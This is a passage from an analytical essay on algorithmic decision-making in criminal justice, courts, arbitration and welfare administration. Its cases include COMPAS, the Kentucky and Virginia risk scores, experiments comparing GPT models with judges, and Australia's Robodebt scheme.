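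In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and the same assumed positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), the false positive rates would be about 45 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants. ProPublica found a wider gap, partly because COMPAS missed more of the white defendants who reoffended. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly, so moving the cutoff for a high rating does not remove it.

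The consequences depend on what the court does with a high rating. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The average difference in penalty between the groups is then the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in how often each group is rated high risk. If a high rating means six months in jail and a low one means none, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average about a month and a half longer than their counterparts in group B.

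The base rates are also open to dispute, because courts observe arrests and convictions rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the measured difference in reoffending reflects policing. A tool could then have the same PPV for both groups in the recorded data while overstating the risk that Black defendants pose.

Northpointe treated people as alike if they had the same predicted risk, while ProPublica treated them as alike if they later behaved the same way. Both are reasonable readings of "treating like cases alike". Neither mathematics nor Rothstein and Teorell's definition of impartiality, which requires officials to consider only what the law specified beforehand, determines which to use. The choice affects how wrongful jailing is distributed among groups of citizens, so it is a political decision, even if a company makes it while designing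 a product and no legislator knows about it.

### Kentucky's advice to judges

In June 2011 Kentucky moved from informing judges to recommending decisions, the second of the four steps. The state had long calculated risk levels. A new law made judges consider them and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. About 90 per cent of cases fell into those two levels, but just before the law judges were waiving money bail in only 32 per cent of them.

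An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The state calculated risk the same way before and after June 2011, but a defendant with 13 points now received a recommendation, while one with 14 did not. Albright compared how decisions changed on either side of that cutoff and found that the policy increased lenient decisions by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk cases.

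Some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. Albright's 2025 version estimates that judges had already used them in about 80 per cent of cases, and puts the effect of the recommendation alone at 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the line. Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. Judges learned nothing new about these defendants from a "low risk" label, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

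This matters for the argument about gradual handovers because a one-sentence recommendation in a statute changed many of the judges' bail decisions without changing their formal powers. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it.

The public may not blame judges any less for following an algorithm. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver kills a pedestrian. Some participants read that an algorithm had recommended probation, others that it had recommended prison, and others that the judge had received no advice. In the first experiment, people blamed the judge slightly more for agreeing with the algorithm than for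 deciding alone. This difference did not appear in a second experiment, but the researchers found no sign in either experiment that agreement reduced blame. Judges could still be following algorithms because they wrongly expect protection from public blame, or because they want protection from politicians and reporters, whom the researchers did not study.

According to The Intercept (2020), a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people in Kentucky released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The American Constitution Society's brief reports that the overall release rate rose by 4 points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. The overall rate rose less than the rate of release without bail, presumably because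 some of the people who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

Judges also departed from the recommendations differently for Black and white defendants. Albright's 2024 version estimates that a recommendation raised the chance of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races much alike. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had always followed the recommendations, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

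Some judges may have used their discretion to discriminate, but Albright attributes most of the racial difference to where the judges sat. Judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. The tool therefore widened a racial gap even though it gave the same advice across the state, because some courts followed that advice and others did not.

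Kentucky has also tried taking the judge out of the decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a programme that automatically released, without bail, people arrested for low-level offences. It cut total hours in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. An automatic rule can evidently reduce jailing, which recommendations failed to do. But this rule covered only minor cases and could only release people, so its mistakes did not jail anyone innocent.

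### Virginia's young offenders

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The aim was to keep low-risk offenders convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail or prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final say in both kinds of case.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just above and just below the scores at which the recommendation changed. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a milder penalty were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail received one.

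Longer sentences for people with high scores cancelled out shorter ones for people with low scores, so the overall use of jail and prison for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the new sentences were better targeted. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges' treatment of young people explains much of this. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores. But judges have traditionally shown young people mercy because they consider them less to blame for what they do. After Virginia introduced the tool, young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had fully complied with the tool. Young defendants' sentence lengths rose by 12 per cent relative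 to those of older defendants, compared with 53 per cent under full compliance.

Judges' leniency toward young defendants weakens the New York estimates as a forecast of what a score will achieve in court. A researcher who sees a judge release a high-risk nineteen-year-old may count it as a failure of prediction, but the judge may have known the risk and decided that someone so young deserved another chance. A better prediction would not change that decision, so it would not produce the gain the researcher expected. Replacing the judge would produce that gain, but only by abandoning a principle that many people would defend.

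Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that strict adherence to the risk scores would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. In an earlier version of the study, they found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Racial disparities did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants who had the same score.

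Sentences fell on average under the sex-offence tool, even though the guidelines allowed it only to support longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically by giving them a justification to cite for leniency, much as Albright proposes for Kentucky. Several judges told the two researchers that a judge faces far worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have.

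Judges elsewhere have responded no more predictably to risk scores. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which Jennifer Skeem and colleagues gave judges written cases with and without a risk estimate. With the estimate, the probability of incarceration fell from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent for relatively poor ones. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random selection of real cases. It made little difference overall to the judge's decisions.

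An opinion article in The Hill reports that the number of people detained before trial fell dramatically in New Jersey after the state adopted risk scores, but that the detention rate rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey almost abolished money bail at the same time, so the drop cannot be credited to the scores alone.

Many judges ignored the scores, and others used them when it suited their own aims, so automation bias alone does not explain these results. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) found that pretrial officers, who administer the assessments, also override the recommendations. A corrupt officer could therefore sell a favour before the case reached the judge.

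A score could make such favours easier to detect. If one judge regularly released high-risk defendants who had hired the same lawyer, an auditor could compare those releases with other judges' decisions about defendants with similar scores. The studies of Kentucky and Virginia looked for differences by race and age, not for signs of bribery, so this possible benefit remains untested.

### State v. Loomis

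Defendants have had little success challenging the tools themselves. The leading case began in Wisconsin in 2013, when prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report to the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on every scale shown. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and imposed six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

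In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that nobody can contest a COMPAS risk score without knowing how the company calculates it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also ruled that a score must not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017.

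The Wisconsin court required every report containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores come from data about groups, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
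- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing but to help corrections officials make decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

The warnings are accurate, but a judge can do little with them. A judge who knows that some studies have raised questions about race still doesn't know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 4. The distinction between permitted and forbidden uses is also hard to apply, because when a judge concludes that an offender is too dangerous for community supervision, the alternative is usually prison.

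The court accepted the sentencing judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, but Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that advice can change decisions even when it adds no information. A judge cannot easily tell by introspection whether that has happened in a particular case, and an appeal court cannot rerun the sentencing without the score.

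Secrecy matters most when a defendant tries to correct an error. The invented defendant in Kentucky could read the points table, prove that the pending case was over, and show that the rating should drop from high to moderate. Loomis could check the answers entered into COMPAS, many of which came from public records or from Loomis, but could not find out which ones affected the score. Without the company's help, a defendant who spots a mistake cannot show that it changed the score. The weights also reflect a choice between Northpointe's and ProPublica's definitions of fairness, and keeping the formula secret prevents the public from debating that choice.

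Using statistics does not make these problems inevitable. The PSA's factors and weights are public, and COMPAS has no large advantage in accuracy to justify its secrecy. Courts could refuse to buy any tool whose formula a defendant cannot inspect. *Judging Risk* found that Virginia's judges varied widely in their use of the scores and were divided about their value. It also points out that criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations on assessment criteria and peer review that exist in other areas of law.

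### Repeal and replacement

The tools remain widespread. A 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, found that every state used an algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system. Albright said in April 2025 that more than 40 counties used the PSA. But several states have limited what the scores can do, or chosen another way to reduce the use of money bail.

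Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) record that New York City's non-profit Criminal Justice Agency paid for the University of Chicago Crime Lab to build a new risk algorithm. Within a few years, in January 2020, a state law required judges to release most people arrested for nonviolent offences without bail, whatever their risk. Yale Scientific called the role of risk assessment in such cases "essentially obsolete". The legislature has since amended the law several times to give judges more room to set bail, so the scores may matter in more cases than they did when the law took effect.

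California's legislature voted in 2018 to replace money bail with a system based on risk assessment. The bail industry opposed the law because it would have destroyed their business, and some civil rights groups opposed it because they expected the scores to be biased. In November 2020, about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law in a referendum. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023 without replacing it with risk scores. Its judges may consult a risk tool but may not detain someone based on the tool alone.

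The history of American risk scores gives only limited support to the idea that each handover of authority makes the next easier. Kentucky comes closest to this pattern. Its officials first told judges the risk, then the legislature recommended decisions, and later the state released some people automatically. But Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old practice after the second step, as judges in Virginia did, and California voters stopped a similar change before it began.

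Taking back authority was also fairly easy. A legislature could pass a law, or judges could give the scores less weight. Judges had never stopped deciding cases, so no one had to relearn the work or rehire staff. But a reversal could not undo the weeks that people had already spent in jail because of wrong ratings.

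## Language models that draft or decide judgments

A risk score gives a judge one number to consider. A language model can draft the whole decision, including a summary of the evidence, the relevant precedents, a proposed result and the reasons for it. A judge who signs the draft has formally decided the case, but the model may already have made much of the decision.

### China's similar cases and sentence warnings

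Chinese courts widely use software in everyday judging. Some tools find earlier cases similar to the one before the judge. Others, such as a platform in Jiangsu province, compare a planned sentence with those in similar cases and flag it if it is unusually high or low. Newer tools draft documents. In June 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a language-model system that assists with a case from filing to the draft judgment.

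The main stated aim of these systems is for similar cases to end in similar judgments. This requires narrowing judges' discretion, which a dishonest judge can use to favor whoever pays a bribe. The December 2022 opinions on AI from China's Supreme People's Court list warnings about unusual judgments alongside tools for preventing judicial corruption, so the official reasons for using these systems include keeping judges honest as well as saving time.

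The same opinions forbid AI to decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its output may serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible, and users may decline its help or stop using it at any time.

This is hard to reconcile with a July 2022 South China Morning Post report that judges had to consult the AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The Supreme People's Court's published rules require less. Its 2020 guidance requires judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when the law is unclear. If a party relies on one of the court's official "guiding cases", the judge must state in the judgment whether they followed it and why. Neither document requires judges to justify departing from the software's recommendation, though a local court could.

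A warning can influence judges even without such a duty. If the court president, who affects promotions, also sees it, a cautious judge has a reason to stay close to the average. The right to decline an assistant's help gives judges little protection against monitoring by a superior. The warnings also won't catch every bribe. If sentences for a certain theft usually run from two to four years, a judge can sell a two-year sentence without triggering a warning.

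### Estonia's robot judge

Estonia never built the robot judge it is famous for. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the country was designing one, and other outlets repeated the story. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* described a system that would decide claims under €7,000, and whose decisions could be appealed to a human judge. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition".

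The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure for collecting debts. One department of one courthouse handled these orders, which made up about half of all civil cases. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), a computer now uses information the parties supply to generate orders for claims of up to €8,000, and creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. Court staff check jurisdiction and the delivery of documents. The official description contains no express notice to the parties that software produces the initial decision.

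The myth was therefore wrong about the judge but roughly right about small claims. An order for payment needs little judgment, because the procedure is for uncontested debts and a claim leaves it if the debtor objects. It still belongs to the third of the four steps, since the order takes effect unless somebody intervenes. The ministry wanted to reduce workload and made no claim about the honesty of Estonian judges.

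Estonia's plan for its courts up to 2030 includes AI-assisted draft decisions, especially in standardised cases, with judges keeping final responsibility. In 2020 the chief justice, Villu Kõve, would not rule out AI handling some standard matters from start to finish, with people involved only in disputes or appeals.

### The AI arbitrator

Private dispute resolution has moved closer to letting AI decide cases. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute with a binding award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes with two parties and no oral hearing (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool from a major arbitration body that generates awards. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction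 awards, and its use is voluntary.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has an AI arbitrator that drafts awards after the parties check whether it has understood their submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and signs it, according to the AAA's *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA advertises speed and low cost, without suggesting that its human arbitrators take bribes.

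The human signature matters more in arbitration than in court, because there is hardly any appeal. Under US federal law, a court can set aside an award for corruption, evident partiality or a few other serious defects, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the contract. If the reviewing arbitrator misses the AI's mistake, the award will probably stand. A commentary in Mealey's (2026) also questions whether the process satisfies due process and whether courts in other countries would enforce the awards.

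Demand for the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator has been slow. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued an award by March 2026, and Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. In March, the AAA also launched a simulator that gives one party a non-binding predicted decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). It expected to extend the AI arbitrator to more kinds of dispute later in the year.

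| System | What was promised | What authority moved | What review remains | What reversal would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's court software | Uniform rulings, control of judges, less work | It informs, recommends and drafts | The judge decides, and the parties can appeal | Judges can decline its help, but the courts control the warnings |
| Estonia's payment orders | Less work for the courts | Software prepares orders that creditors can enforce | Staff make limited checks, and the debtor can object | Staff to process a large share of civil cases by hand |
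| AAA's AI arbitrator | Faster, cheaper awards | It drafts the whole award | A human arbitrator signs, and courts can rarely intervene | The parties choose an ordinary arbitrator |

### Judges who consult a chatbot

Elsewhere, judges have often started using AI without waiting for an official system. A Colombian judge openly used it to help make a ruling in 2023, as Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* recounts. In 2024 the American appeal judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not decide the case. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges now use AI in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

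Newsom told the parties about the model's advice. Other judges may have no duty to disclose such advice, and a losing party cannot challenge it if nobody discloses it. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging practice of "simulated judgments", in which a model helps to write the opinion while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. People outside the judge's office cannot distinguish this from a judge signing whatever the model produced.

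The EU's AI Act classes most AI for the administration of justice as high-risk, which permits it under strict obligations rather than banning it outright.

### A war crimes appeal

Researchers can test whether models are more impartial than judges by giving both the same case. In *Judge AI* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and then to 91 law students.

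The appeal was closely modelled on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal convicted of aiding war crimes. The appeals chamber overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that Perišić's support was "specifically directed" at the crimes. In the experiment, participants received a real precedent that either required specific direction, which favoured the defendant, or did not. They also read about one of two invented defendants, either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. The differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant.

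Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The differences they report imply roughly these shares of decisions upholding the conviction:

| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

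GPT-4o followed precedent, and the small difference in its treatment of the two defendants was not statistically significant. The judges were much harder on the unrepentant Serb and did not follow precedent at all. They even upheld the conviction more often when precedent favored reversing it, though this may be due to the small sample. They also had only an hour, and the precedent was persuasive, not binding. One could argue that remorse is some evidence of what the defendant had intended, which would make it legally relevant.

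None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, even though it strongly influenced their decisions. A bribe could therefore also influence a judgment without appearing in the written reasons.

Posner and Saran also tested four newer models that could read the whole file, each at two settings for randomness. The defendant's character affected the result in half of these eight tests, though in one of them the model was harder on the sympathetic man. They suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues because its memory limit forced them to summarise the precedent and the trial judgment, but the details about character were in the facts and briefs, which it received in full. Immunity to sympathy therefore looks more like a trait of particular models than of machines in general.

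### A car accident in Kansas

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute. It repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had to choose which state's law applied to a car accident. Nebraska law allowed the injured passenger the full $750,000 for pain, scarring and similar losses, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. A judge sitting in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota had to work out which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and apply its law. The experiment's designers took this to be the state where both parties had lived.

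GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31 per cent of their cases although the law called for it in 46 per cent. They departed from the law more often under South Dakota's vaguer standard. Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one right answer, so the gap between GPT-5 and the judges may be smaller than it looks.

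The researchers also varied which party deserved sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer, and neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic side. The judges apparently departed from the rule because they thought injured people should be fully compensated, so this result is not proof that machines are more impartial. The evidence that judges favour people they like more than models do therefore comes mainly from the war crimes experiment and its 31 judges.

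### Changing the wording, the party or the run

A litigant also needs to know whether rephrasing the question would change a model's answer. GPT-5 gave the same answer in the car accident case even when Posner and Saran told it that it was part of an experiment and asked it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o was less consistent in the war crimes case. When told to take sympathy into account, as real judges do, it still ignored sympathy, but precedent no longer affected its decisions. An official who writes the instructions could thus make a model follow the law less closely without mentioning the law. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested a range of newer models on the ordinary meaning of words, also urges caution about using them for legal interpretation.

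Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments isolates a party's identity. The two war crimes defendants differed in nationality, remorse and later conduct all at once, so a bias against Serbs could have hidden behind the other differences. A better test would change only the name, or only the way a witness speaks. There is reason to try the latter. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, cite research that found strong hidden stereotypes in language models against speakers of African American English. (In their own survey experiment, people generally rated judges who used AI as less legitimate than those who relied on expertise.)

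A model can give different answers when asked about the same hard case more than once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from real disputes and asked each model the same question several times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answer about who should win, even with the randomness setting at zero. Some models did this on up to half of the questions. Those models are old now, and GPT-5's 200 correct answers are much more reassuring. But the car accident case had a fairly clear answer, and people tend to litigate cases without one.

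Instability also makes corruption easier. Suppose a model favours each side half the time. A bribed clerk who runs it five times has a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent, chance of getting at least one draft that favours the briber, and can give that one to the judge. The judge may trust it because it is well argued and the model has no motive to cheat. Courts could prevent this by logging every run, or by allowing only one.

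### Mercy and uniform rules

Suppose two people each file an appeal one day late. One was in hospital, and the other plays golf with the judge. A decision-maker who applies the deadline strictly rejects both appeals. A judge who is willing to bend it can help the patient, but can also help the friend and call it compassion. People who mainly fear favouritism will therefore see immunity to sympathy as a merit, while those who want mercy or equity (the power to soften a rule that would produce an unjust result) will see it as a defect.

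Legal scholars call the strict approach formalism. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and many think this makes the law better. Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. Their main argument is that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that nobody would want students to replace judges. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because students lack experience in tasks such as questioning witnesses and managing trials, but could still be better than judges at the experiment's one task, applying a precedent to a written file.

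A better argument is that rules are incomplete. A legislature could write an exception for people in hospital, and a model would apply it to everyone, but the legislature cannot foresee every hard case. When Virginia's judges treated young offenders more leniently than the risk scores recommended, they were following a principle that the scores left out.

Judges sometimes apply rules they dislike. In Norton and Rapoport (2025), the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says in response to *Judge AI* that if the law compels a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". But a judge can warn the lawyers beforehand that they should settle, and can urge a higher court to reconsider the rule. A system that only produces judgments would lack these ways of softening the law without breaking it.

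Posner and Saran suspect that models are formalists because they learn from published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as the result of rules alone. If so, developers cannot make a model merciful just by training it on judgments, because judgments omit the role of mercy. For close calls, Posner told an audience in Chicago, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Posner would accept AI for low-stakes disputes that rules can settle mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

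### One mistake in every courtroom

In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1 was right half the time, about as often as the judges. The judges made errors in most versions of the case, but GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, perhaps because it always favored the law of the state where the parties lived. If every judge in Wyoming had relied on it, every such case in the state would have been decided wrongly.

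Human judges often make different errors, which helps courts find them. When two judges reach opposite results on the same facts, somebody appeals and a higher court settles the question. If all judges use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like settled law.

Panels of judges lose some of their value for the same reason. Suppose three judges each have an independent 20 per cent chance of getting a case wrong. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6 per cent) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.8 per cent), so the panel errs in 10.4 per cent of cases. If all three follow one model that errs in 20 per cent of cases, the panel also errs in 20 per cent. An appeal to a court that uses the same model adds no protection either.

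A single shared error has the advantage of being easier to correct. Once someone notices that the model misapplies Wyoming's rule, its developer may be able to fix it for every court at once, whereas nobody can quickly retrain hundreds of judges. But people who have already lost because of the error would still need their cases reopened.

A model that many courts share is also a more attractive target for manipulation. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, one speaker cited research suggesting that for as little as $60 someone could plant false material in models' training data and have it appear in their answers. The supplier could influence a model's answers without such tampering. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects that private interests inevitably shape these models. The essay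 on Schneier's site accepts judges choosing their own AI tools but warns against one company's product dominating the judiciary.

Using more than one model would help courts catch errors if the models made different mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got right all the Wyoming cases that GPT-4.1 got wrong, so a court that ran either of them alongside GPT-4.1 would have noticed the disagreement. A drive for uniform rulings naturally leads to a national system with one approved model, and courts in that system would not have this warning.

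## Automated welfare enforcement in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

Welfare agencies decide far more cases than courts do, so one faulty rule in their software can harm thousands of people before any of them reaches a judge. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all used software to find claimants who had received too much in benefits. The governments promised savings, fraud control and, in Amsterdam, equal treatment. None argued that it needed the software because its staff took bribes. These schemes are therefore weak evidence on whether machines are less corrupt than people, but much better evidence on what happens when an agency uses software to accuse people and removes the staff who used to check cases.

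Much of the software was very simple. Australia's divided a person's yearly income by the number of fortnights in a year, and Michigan's followed fixed rules. The repayment rule that ruined many Dutch families was an interpretation of the law that could be applied without a computer.

### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran, under several official titles, from 2015 to 2019. Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Before Robodebt, the department had long compared the earnings people declared with the figures their employers gave the tax office, and it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer.

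In 2015 the government adopted a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by automating this work. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later examined the scheme. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department planned to process about 867,000 mismatches from three tax years. Each person received a letter asking them to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt. It could also add a 10 per cent penalty.

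Suppose a person earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. Averaging the income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight. To calculate the resulting debt, assume a benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
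| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the person received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

The system would bill the person A$5,850 (13 × A$450), and the penalty would raise this to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits for half the year would also have a yearly income of A$26,000, but would actually owe the same A$5,850. If the employer reports only the yearly total, the two people look identical, so even a more advanced program could not tell them apart using the same data.

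An expert witness to the inquiry wrote in Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. This is especially true of students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Before 2015 the department had to find evidence that a debt existed, but under Robodebt recipients had to show that it did not. The records they needed could be five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and many former recipients had moved and never saw the letter.

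The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online, and it told staff to send callers back to the website. A long-serving employee complained in January 2017 that staff could not check the system's results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Robodebt was at the third of the four steps, in which a decision takes effect unless somebody intervenes, but the person who had to intervene was usually the one the system had accused.

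In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, which suggested that roughly 60 per cent of cases would end in a debt that was based on averaging and probably wrong. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed.

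### Five years of legal warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But the version that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change.

By Christmas 2016, newspapers had carried many reports of wrong debts and an account of a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated the scheme. Officials falsely told the Ombudsman's office that they had changed the plan after the 2014 advice to satisfy the lawyers. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this finding against their critics for the next two years.

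Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. Several members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set debts aside because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those people's cases and went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 a law firm's draft opinion also concluded that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

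Two court cases in 2019 ended the scheme. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But it also consulted the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. On 19 November, five years after the first legal warning, the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averages alone. Later that month the government settled the second case, and the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

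The government cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion and refunded the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid. A class action, summarised in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), led to further compensation of about A$112 million. The claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and a second settlement followed.

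In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving that second settlement, Beach (2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The settlement adds A$475 million in compensation. The lawyers administering it expect to make standard payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and in mid-2028 to start paying people who chose an individual assessment (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). RNZ (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the cancelled debts, so the government has not paid out all of it.

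The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish the business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. Publishing the averaging rule in 2015 would probably have exposed its flaw, because anyone with an irregular job could have spotted it.

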